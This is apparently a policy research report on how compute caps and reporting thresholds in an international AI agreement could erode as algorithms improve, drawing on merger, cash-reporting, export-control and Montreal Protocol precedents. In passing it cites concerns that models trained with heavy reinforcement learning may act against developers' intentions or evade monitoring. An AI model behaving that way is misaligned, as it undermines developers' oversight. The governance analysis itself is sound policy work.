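Anthropic responded on 4 December with a loss curve for its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argues that loss is useful for research but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model now learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

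Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used. They come from OpenAI's record and from Anthropic's internal version of a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

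An authority that estimated a from pretraining loss alone would therefore miss much of the erosion. But these figures aren't enough to calculate a, because reinforcement learning also takes compute. If OpenAI used a lot of compute to turn GPT-4o's base model into o3, part of the 22-point rise came from extra FLOP, which would count towards the cap. Calculating a would require the total training compute of both models.

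凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of the post, gives Kaplan's other objections. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit on loss might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would track loss alongside the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. To estimate a, an authority would need to compare the capabilities of finished models with their total training compute.

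### McCandlish's statement on Claude

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and several used much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

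This is better evidence about capability per FLOP than any loss curve. xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 used at least five times as much compute as most of these newer Claude models. That comparison is between different companies as well as different years, so it doesn't show that a is 5 or more. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If Anthropic was already three times as efficient as xAI in 2025, most of the difference did not come from progress in 2026. Estimating a properly would require two equally capable models from different years, with exact compute figures for both, but the statement gives only an upper limit on compute for an unnamed group of models.

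The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's most capable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, matching Claude Fable 5 with those methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

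The statement does show how far below some of the proposed caps frontier models already are. A model that used 10^26 FLOP is ten times below the cap that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose, and only ten times above their reporting thresholds. If a is 3, developers could reproduce it without reporting in 2.1 years, and if a is 10, in one year. Neither proposal set its cap to block today's models, but anyone who thinks those models are already close to dangerous should consider half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, already gone.

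Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about domestic law. It supported a threshold of 10^26 in California, where the law provides for reviewing the figure, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), this tenfold reduction offsets about two years of progress.

Companies hold better evidence than they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of it. An authority would probably need a legal right to see such data before it could estimate *a* with any confidence.

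### Holding efficiency still by restricting research

MIRI's draft would counter this erosion by restricting research. Inspectors would probably enforce the restrictions with a "Whitelist" of algorithms that existed before the agreement. If the restrictions worked perfectly, a would stay at 1 and the gap would last indefinitely.

The list changes the erosion formula in an interesting way. Because inspectors check only reported runs, a developer with a secret method has to wait until the method is efficient enough to reach the dangerous capability below the tier. With a cap set at exactly the right level, that requires a gain of g. The gap then measures how much secret progress the agreement can survive, and for it to last T years the secret gain each year must be no more than

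a = g^(1/T)

| Gap | To last 5 years | To last 10 years | To last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

So the restrictions don't have to stop progress completely. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year (*a* = 3), a gap of 100 lasts a decade as long as the restrictions remove 58% of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. With a gap of 10, they would have to remove 79%.

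MIRI admits that its reporting tier is a gamble on how well these restrictions hold, and names large hidden clusters as a further problem. Lowering the tier would guard against more secret progress, but there is a limit to how low it can go. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's text thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on a single H100. No reporting rule could realistically cover runs that small, so the commenter would design the agreement on the assumption that it never has to cover them.

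### Why the restrictions might leak

Much algorithmic research needs very little compute. For most of the improvements they studied, Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect on models small enough to train far below any proposed reporting tier. A group could continue such research with a few chips and carry the results on a memory stick.

Some of the methods that could erode the gap already exist. If Anthropic really is more efficient than its rivals, it has techniques they lack, and the same may be true of other leading companies. These methods predate the agreement, so they would presumably be permitted. Suppose one company's secret methods are three times as efficient as those everyone else uses, and former employees gradually spread them. Everyone else would become three times as efficient without any new research. Negotiators could allow for this by choosing a cap that is safe even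 with the best private methods, but companies would have to disclose those methods first.

Data would be hard to police as well. It is much harder for an inspector to tell whether somebody selected the training text with a forbidden technique than to check whether a program uses a forbidden algorithm. The choice of data can have a substantial effect on training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who claim that their new dataset made training ten times as efficient, although most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of 3 of each other.

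The most serious difficulty may be that AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, however much compute went into them. McCandlish expects AI to speed up algorithmic progress even if training runs do not grow much. A secret project might therefore need a copy of a good existing model more than a large research staff. MIRI concedes that research restrictions would be harder to verify if AI capable of AI research became widespread.

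### Why leakage might be slow

The best reason for optimism is that large improvements can be hard to recognise in small experiments. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a researcher limited to tiny runs might have dismissed it as modest. Gundlach and colleagues infer that compute limits would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this with a simple model:

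capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until somebody trains with more compute. If this model is right, a cap on compute would eventually stop the erosion by itself. But the paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to train at large scale. Under a cap, secret researchers would have strong reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, and past experience gives little evidence of how many such algorithms exist.

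Secrecy slows the spread of ideas too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that small developers might fall behind if leading companies keep their innovations secret, or if the innovations only work with a company's own models and hardware. An illegal research group would have to be even more secretive, and would lose the help of published papers and outside colleagues. But the paper also finds that small developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely.

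A few large discoveries seem to account for most past progress, so secret research might achieve very little for years and then use up much of the gap at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that at 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer was equivalent to a 6.6-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 28. A tenfold gap would cover one such discovery at the central estimate but not at the top of the interval. A 100-fold gap would cover both cases, though a 28-fold gain would leave a factor of less than 4 for everything else.

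Research restrictions would probably slow erosion considerably without stopping it. Under strict restrictions, a reasonable guess for a is 1.5, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' figures for very small runs. At that rate, a gap of 100 would last about 11 years. The guess is uncertain because the figures come from open research by humans, and capable AI could make secret research much faster. The authority also couldn't easily check the rate, since it would see only the illegal methods its inspectors found. It would therefore be prudent to make sure that the gap is still acceptable if a is 3. For an agreement without research restrictions, 3 is a sensible central value and 10 a sensible stress test.

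## What happened to reporting thresholds that were indexed, and to those that were not

Better algorithms and cheaper chips would make any fixed compute threshold out of date within a few years, so negotiators have to decide how to adjust it. The United States has handled the same problem in three ways. Congress tied merger-reporting thresholds to the size of the economy, so inflation and growth no longer steadily increase the number of reports. The Treasury left its reporting threshold for cash transactions at the 1972 level, and financial businesses now file about 21 million reports a year, most of which investigators never open. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the thresholds for exporting powerful computers five times in under three years, and in doing so closed the gap between the notice level and the licence level. A compute cap would be harder to maintain than any of these because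 it would have to fall every year by an amount that nobody can measure well.

### Merger reports before and after 2001

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If either agency has concerns, it can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for more information, and can then ask a court to block the deal. This is a reporting tier with a compulsory pause but no cap above it, because the agencies judge each merger by its effect on competition.

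The basic threshold for reporting mergers stayed at $15 million for 24 years. According to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000* (2001), the number of deals reported rose from 1,529 in fiscal 1991 to a record 4,926 in fiscal 2000, and businesses and lawyers complained that the threshold might be too low. Congress raised it to $50 million, effective 1 February 2001, and required yearly adjustments starting in fiscal 2005. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so the increase did little more than offset inflation.

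Companies reported only 1,187 deals in fiscal 2002, 76% fewer than two years before. It would be easy to credit the new threshold with all of this, but the merger boom ended at almost the same time. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2002* puts the total value of reported deals at $565 billion, down from about $3 trillion in fiscal 2000. The agencies also sort deals by size, which makes it possible to separate the two causes. (These tables leave out some reports, such as incomplete ones, so their totals are slightly lower.)

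| | Fiscal 2000 | Fiscal 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals in the size tables | 4,749 | 1,142 | −76% |
| Below $50 million | 2,247 | 2 | −100% |
| $50 million or more | 2,502 | 1,140 | −54% |
| Second requests | 98 | 49 | −50% |
| Share of deals with a second request | 2.1% | 4.3% | doubled |

If the $50 million threshold had already applied in fiscal 2000, it would have removed 47% of the deals. The remaining 2,502 then fell by 54% as companies merged less. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold accounts for about 45% of the total fall and the weaker merger market for 55%. The split is approximate because the amendments also changed other tests, for instance by making deals above $200 million reportable whatever the size of the companies.

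Monthly counts from the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice (2002) show the threshold's effect more directly. Companies reported 13% fewer deals from October 2000 to January 2001 than in the same months a year earlier, and 71% fewer from February to September 2001.

The higher threshold meant that the agencies lost some useful reports, since deals below $50 million had led to 22 of the 98 second requests in fiscal 2000. But the share of reports that led to a second request rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. Dropping the small deals would by itself have raised it to 3.0%. The rest of the rise may mean that large deals had become more worrying, or that officials had more time for each one. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Fiscal Year 2002 Budget Summary*, the agency did move some competition resources to other work, including writing the new rules.

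### How the yearly adjustment works

The adjustment is simple arithmetic. The FTC takes gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce, for the latest fiscal year. It divides this by GNP for the year to September 2003, and multiplies each original threshold by the result:

new threshold = original threshold × (latest GNP / GNP in fiscal 2003)

It announces the new figures in January, and they take effect 30 days after publication.

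The 2026 multiplier is about 2.68. Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) reports that the original $50 million threshold is now $133.9 million, up 5.9% from $126.4 million in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission's official notice lists the original $200 million threshold at $535.5 million. That is still four times the lower threshold, because the FTC multiplies both by the same number. Two compute thresholds tied to a shared index would also keep the same ratio.

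The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the FTC adjusts the thresholds using nominal GNP, which includes inflation. The thresholds therefore follow real growth as well as prices, so a growing economy doesn't gradually push more ordinary deals above them. The formula can also lower the thresholds. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that they tend to rise every year except in recessions.

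Indexing has worked reasonably well. It prevents the slow growth in paperwork that comes from leaving a dollar threshold unchanged. Reorg (2021) gives 2,089 reported deals for fiscal 2019 and 1,637 for fiscal 2020, both less than half the record set in 2000, although the economy had roughly doubled in dollar terms by then. Indexing doesn't smooth out merger booms, because the formula takes no account of how many reports arrive, and filings surged again in 2021.

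### Cash reports and the $10,000 threshold

Banks, casinos and other financial businesses in the United States must report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. Inflation alone has therefore lowered the threshold in real terms by a factor of about seven.

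The number of cash transaction reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. A threshold that kept up with inflation would have cut the total by at least 90% in every year since 2014, and even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut it by 65% in 2023. This implies that lowering the cash threshold tenfold multiplies the number of reports by at least 14. Lowering a compute threshold tenfold would likely multiply the number of reported training runs by only 3 to 10, so a compute tier should be less sensitive to the same proportional change.

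The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) estimates that a report takes eight minutes, and GAO calculates from FinCEN's figures that it costs about $3.40. For 20.9 million reports, that comes to 2.8 million hours and $71 million a year. Some banks and credit unions told GAO that each report actually cost them $10 to $81. At $81, the yearly total would be $1.7 billion.

Investigators had used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million such reports filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO warns that opening a report doesn't prove anyone used it, and that investigators can sometimes read the details in search results without opening the report.

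Law enforcement agencies mostly want to keep the threshold. In GAO's survey, 76% thought that raising it would make it harder to fight crime. They use the reports as a database to search for suspects, so the reports may be useful even though few are opened. But 64% also said they could have worked about as efficiently from the separate reports that banks file on suspicious activity.

Some customers also split their cash into smaller amounts to stay below the threshold, which is a crime if they do it to avoid a report. Banks and other businesses flagged more than 900,000 suspected cases each year from 2019 to 2023, and investigators say these attempts help them catch people. A developer that splits a training run to stay below the reporting tier could similarly be detected, if someone is monitoring the smaller runs.

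GAO's figures also suggest that the dollar amount is a weak guide to which reports matter. In 2023, investigators opened 3.4% of the past decade's reports on amounts above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller amounts. The type of business filing the report made more difference. Investigators opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, and 2.7% of those from banks and similar institutions.

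### Thirty years of advice to send fewer reports

GAO has made much the same complaint since the 1990s. Its *Money Laundering* (1994) told Congress that the volume of cash reports made analysis "difficult, expensive, and time-consuming", and that the government could cut that volume substantially without harming law enforcement. By then, businesses had filed nearly 50 million reports, fewer than they now file in three years. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) recommended wider use of exemptions for low-risk customers. The 2024 report suggested raising the threshold or expanding the exemptions.

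A law enacted in January 2021 ordered the Treasury to review the threshold and report within a year. Almost four years later, FinCEN promised to address GAO's latest recommendations in that review.

Proposals to raise the threshold have continued since then, but there has been no general change. A House bill, H.R. 1799, would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it periodically for inflation. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, supports the bill but notes that government officials had concerns about a higher threshold. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) in October 2025 would also set the threshold at $30,000 and adjust it every five years. That is less than half of what the threshold would be if it had kept pace with inflation since 1972. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that might also depend on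 how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

That same month, however, FinCEN was lowering the threshold for a small group of businesses. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, describes a requirement for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, down from $10,000. The requirement applies to the type of business whose reports investigators open most often.

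### Notice and licence levels for computer exports

The US export controls on high-performance computers in the 1990s are the closest technical precedent for a compute agreement. Officials measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS is a measure of speed, so the controls resemble a limit on clusters more than a limit on training runs.

From 1996, exporters selling to a group of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, needed a licence for machines above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian, and above 2,000 if the buyer was military. After a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained American machines without a licence, Congress passed a stricter rule in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. Exporters had to give the Commerce Department advance notice of any sale to these countries above 2,000 MTOPS, and had to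 apply for a licence if one of several other departments objected within ten days. The Commerce Department also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

Sales to civilian buyers therefore had two thresholds, with a gap of 3.5. The upper one was weaker than a cap because officials could approve a sale above it.

The president could raise the notice level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, a period Congress later shortened to 60. The justification had to cover whether other countries sold similar machines, what military uses the machines might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The table lists the levels by announcement date.

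| Announced | Licence level, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.9 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 1 |

In four years, the notice level rose 95-fold and the licence level 27-fold. The presidents raised them because the processors in ordinary business computers kept catching up with the thresholds. Each increase was defensible on its own, but by 2001 the band in which exporters only had to give notice had disappeared. The delay also made the gap fluctuate. In late 1999 the licence level had already risen to 12,300 while the notice level was still 2,000, so for a few months the licence level was about six times the notice level.

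GAO criticised how officials made these decisions. In 1998 it found that the main study behind the 1996 relaxation offered no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines had become uncontrollable, and that the government had not analysed what countries of concern might do with them. In December 2000, GAO called the whole system ineffective, because a buyer could link many slower, uncontrolled computers to get the performance of a controlled one. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2002 it found that the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS threshold did not fully meet the law's requirements, particularly on military uses and national security.

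The officials had a good argument that controlling machines anyone can buy elsewhere burdens exporters and protects nobody. But the thresholds were supposed to limit a military risk, and a computer that could help design a nuclear weapon in 1998 could still do so in 2002, when it was cheap. Negotiators who raised a compute cap because large training runs had become routine would also be treating availability as a measure of risk. They would have less justification than the officials did, since an agreement that covered all the major chip makers would leave few other places to buy.

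### Indexing for load and indexing for risk

Merger thresholds are indexed to keep the reporting load steady, which usually means raising them. A compute cap is meant to keep risk steady, so if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the cap has to fall by two-thirds each year to keep blocking the same capability.

GNP growth has multiplied the merger thresholds by 2.68 since fiscal 2003, or about 4.6% a year. A compute cap that tracked a threefold annual efficiency gain would fall by more than a factor of 2.68 in its first year. Congress can let the FTC adjust its figures every January because a delay of a few months makes almost no difference. A compute cap adjusted six months late would be too high by a factor of 1.7.

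The merger index also rests on a statistic that economists produce for other purposes, with a settled method and fairly small revisions. Nobody publishes an official figure for algorithmic efficiency, and the confidence interval for the usual estimate runs from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 6.3 a year. Five years of indexing would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 5 × 10^22 at the lower rate, which is still a serious training run, and to 10^20 at the higher rate, which a single H100 could do. An authority that applied such a formula without checking it could ban student projects or leave the cap hundreds of times too high.

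A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise, so the harm from not updating it is extra paperwork. The cash reporting threshold has stayed the same for over 50 years partly because investigators don't mind having too many reports. By contrast, a fixed compute cap becomes laxer as algorithms improve, and the developers who benefit have no reason to complain.

Indexing the reporting tier could also close the gap between it and the cap. A tier indexed on the model of the merger rule might rise with the computing power that a dollar buys, about 1.3-fold a year, so that it always caught runs of the same cost. If the cap fell threefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 3.9 annually. A 100-fold gap would disappear in 3.4 years and a 10-fold gap in 1.7. The export controls lost their gap while both thresholds moved in the same direction, and a compute agreement could lose its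 gap faster if the two moved towards each other.

A falling threshold can also cause problems for work already under way. Lowenstein Sandler explains that the merger threshold in force when a deal closes is the one that applies. When the threshold rises, the worst that usually happens is that companies prepare a report they turn out not to need. If a compute cap worked the same way and fell during a long training run, a run that was lawful when it began could become illegal before it finished.

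Lowering a threshold is also harder politically, because it places new duties on people who had none. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, and formally dropped the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes the wider proposal as controversial and six years old. FinCEN did lower the cash threshold along the border, but only for certain businesses in two states. A compute cap would have to fall every year for every developer in the world, and negotiators would probably find it easier to agree on the reductions in advance than to vote for each one as it came due.

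## Writing a rule to adjust both tiers over time

For most agreements, the best rule is probably to lower the cap and the reporting tier together once a year, by a factor fixed at signing, with each cut taking effect unless the parties vote to change it. This preserves the gap between them and holds the capability of the largest lawful training run roughly steady. If efficiency triples every year, the cuts can't continue for long, because within a few years both thresholds would fall to runs so small that inspectors could rarely find them.

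### Which line moves, and in which direction

Suppose an agreement starts with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a reporting tier of 10^22, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The table compares four designs after three years. The last column shows how many FLOP it would have taken at signing to train a model as capable as the largest one allowed after three years.

| Design | Cap | Reporting tier | Gap | Largest lawful run, in FLOP at signing |
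|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines stay fixed | 10^24 | 10^22 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Both fall threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 100 | 10^24 |
| Only the cap falls threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^22 | 3.7 | 10^24 |
| The cap falls threefold, the tier rises 1.5-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1.1 | 10^24 |

Fixed thresholds are the easiest to obey because nobody has to learn a new number. But after three years, developers just under either threshold can do 27 times as much as the negotiators intended.

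Lowering both thresholds solves this and preserves the gap, but it creates more paperwork. If lowering a threshold tenfold multiplies the runs above it by 3 to 10, as estimated earlier, the number of reports grows by a factor of 1.7 to 3 each year. By the third year, the reporting tier would cover runs that cost about $500 at today's prices and take eleven days on a single H100.

Lowering only the cap spares small developers, but it shrinks the gap. A gap that starts at 100 drops below 10 after 2.1 years. After 2.7 years it is below 5, so it may no longer cover honest measurement error, and after 4.2 years the cap reaches the reporting tier. This design suits an agreement that its parties expect to replace within two years, or one that starts with a gap of 1,000.

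The last design is the worst. An authority with too many reports might want to multiply the reporting tier by 1.5 each year, which would offset yearly growth of about 20% to 50% in the number of runs. If the cap also falls threefold each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4.5 a year. It is below 10 after 18 months and gone after about three years. From then on, developers would have to report only runs that were already illegal. Accepting short notices for small runs would reduce the workload without closing the gap.

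Other limits have to move as well. Scher and colleagues cap further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, only ten times the reporting tier, so lowering the caps but not the reporting tier would close that gap in 2.1 years. They also note that if efficiency triples each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls by two-thirds each year. Their limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. They conclude that any verification system that isn't draconian would last only a few years at that rate of progress, which is their main reason for restricting research.

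### What to measure

The size of each cut could come from an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, a capability index, the size of the largest known runs, or a schedule written into the agreement.

An efficiency estimate is the most direct measure, but researchers disagree widely about it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. After one year, a cap of 10^24 would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 under the lowest estimate and to 1.7 × 10^22, barely above the original reporting tier, under the highest. Developers also hold most of the evidence, so a company that wanted a higher cap could make progress look slow by publishing less.

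The authority could gather some evidence itself. Scher and colleagues propose letting the Coalition Technical Body test models that developers trained in the declaration band, and use the results to decide whether to revise the thresholds. The body would know exactly how much compute each model had used, which outside researchers rarely do. But runs in the band may use only approved methods, so these tests would mostly detect better data and prompting, and would miss secret algorithms, which are the bigger threat to the gap.

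Research groups such as Epoch AI combine results from many tests into capability indices. A rule could record, at signing, the best score of any model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and each year move the cap to the smallest amount of compute with which anyone has matched that score. A single open developer would be enough to reveal progress that others were hiding, but any developer that understated its compute could lower the cap for everyone. A good score might also mean only that a developer had trained its model on similar questions. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

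A domestic law might reasonably require reports on any model within a factor of ten of the largest known training run. That measure is a single number, and Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that the rule would cover a steady 15 or so new models a year. The largest run would be a bad index for a cap, though. If the cap were a fixed fraction of it, the cap would rise fivefold a year on the current trend, when it ought to fall. A developer could also raise everyone's limit by training a larger model. Once the agreement stopped runs from growing, the index would stop changing, no matter how much algorithms improved.

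A preset schedule needs no data after signing, so developers can influence it only during the negotiations. Everyone also knows the cap years ahead. But errors in the schedule compound. If it assumes a threefold annual gain and the true gain is sixfold, the cap is twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. If the true gain is twofold, the cap is too low by a factor of 3.4 after three years.

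The schedule is the best starting point because the other three measures are too uncertain, or too easy to influence, to be used for adjusting the tiers automatically. The authority should still use efficiency estimates and test results to correct the schedule.

### How often

Just before each cut, the cap is too high by the efficiency gained since the last one. If efficiency triples every year, that is a factor of 1.3 with quarterly cuts, 3 with annual cuts and 27 with cuts every three years. Cutting more often than quarterly would achieve little, because each step would be smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a developer's own count of compute.

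A yearly cut is easier to plan around. Negotiators can remove the lag by setting each year's cap at the level they want for the end of that year, though the cap is then up to three times stricter than necessary in January.

Three years is much too long to wait between adjustments to the two tiers. Scher and colleagues schedule a conference every three years to review the whole agreement, but they admit that AI may change too fast for that interval.

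### Who decides

Their draft does allow faster changes to the thresholds. The Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs approval from the Executive Council. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the change. The same procedure covers the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research.

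Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to loosen the rules. It does protect against a vote to raise the cap, but a fixed cap loosens over time without one, so a government that wants a looser cap only has to veto every reduction. The Director-General could order an emergency cut, but it would lapse after a month. The Director-General might also hesitate to order one, since the council makes the appointment and can recall them.

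The EU AI Act makes blocking a change harder. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, but no single government has a veto. However, the thresholds are supposed to "reflect the state of the art", which could justify lowering them because algorithms have improved or raising them because ordinary models have grown.

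California considered letting state officials update its definitions but left that power with the legislature. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of its successor, SB 53, let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, so legislators have to pass a new law to move the 10^26 line. They recognized that the line might become outdated, and included a finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic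 risks and need further legislation.

In November 2026, California published recommendations for strengthening the law. The main proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) concern what developers must do rather than where the 10^26 line should be. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. If the baseline standards applied to every company, the exact position of the line would matter less. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would go back to letting a regulator adjust the line. One of its tests for a covered company is training above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

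The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best model for an international compute agreement. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, but tightening the limits on a chemical already covered requires only an "adjustment". If parties can't reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, usually six months after the official notice.

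The parties used this power repeatedly. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 for developed countries. If each adjustment had needed ratification, some countries would probably still have been debating the first adjustment when the second was due.

A compute agreement could divide its changes in the same way. Moving the cap, the tier or the cluster limit would be an adjustment, while adding a limit on the compute used to run models would be an amendment. The voting rule would be harder to copy, because the United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them on something so important to their security. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had increasingly good substitutes for the chemicals they were giving up, but there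 may be no substitute for a very large training run.

### Automatic cuts or expert review

Experts can consider things that a formula leaves out. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, as it did with the Transformer, and a schedule that assumed a threefold gain would leave the cap much too high after a jump. Experts can also see confidential evidence and recognise when research restrictions are working and cuts to the cap are unnecessary.

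But expert review needs evidence, which may come too late. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes how policymakers who act early can lock in ineffective rules, while those who delay can leave people exposed to serious harm. Barnett argues that there are no clear signs before a point of no return, and therefore recommends acting early. This argument is strong for a compute cap, because governments can raise a cap that was too low but can't easily undo the training of a dangerous model that a high cap allowed.

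The most useful part of the Montreal Protocol here may be a clause in its original text that made the stricter limit the default. The final cut, to half of 1986 levels, would apply unless the parties voted to stop it, which required a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption.

A default rule would reverse the effect of a veto on a compute cap. Suppose the United States and China vote every year for six years and fail to agree in three. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, those three cuts don't happen, and if efficiency triples each year, the cap ends up 27 times too high unless a later vote makes up for them. Under a default rule, all six cuts happen.

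A default can also lower the cap too far. If research restrictions held efficiency gains to a factor of 1.5 a year, six annual threefold cuts would leave the cap at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 64 times lower than necessary, and one government could block any relief. A cap that low would ban many harmless runs and might wreck support for the agreement.

A reasonable compromise is to let a panel of experts, chosen by the parties, set the size of each cut within limits. For an agreement without research restrictions, the default might be a factor of 3. The panel could choose any factor from 1.5 to 6, and the default would apply if it failed to agree. Only the governments could go outside that range. For an agreement with strict research restrictions, a default factor of 1.5 would be more sensible, and the panel could order larger cuts if inspectors found forbidden methods in use.

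The Director-General should keep the emergency power, with one change. An emergency cut would stay in force after 30 days unless the council voted to reverse it, and the panel would have to review it within, say, three months. Because this gives one official a lot of power, it should allow only cuts, and raising the cap would always need a vote.

### How far the lines can fall

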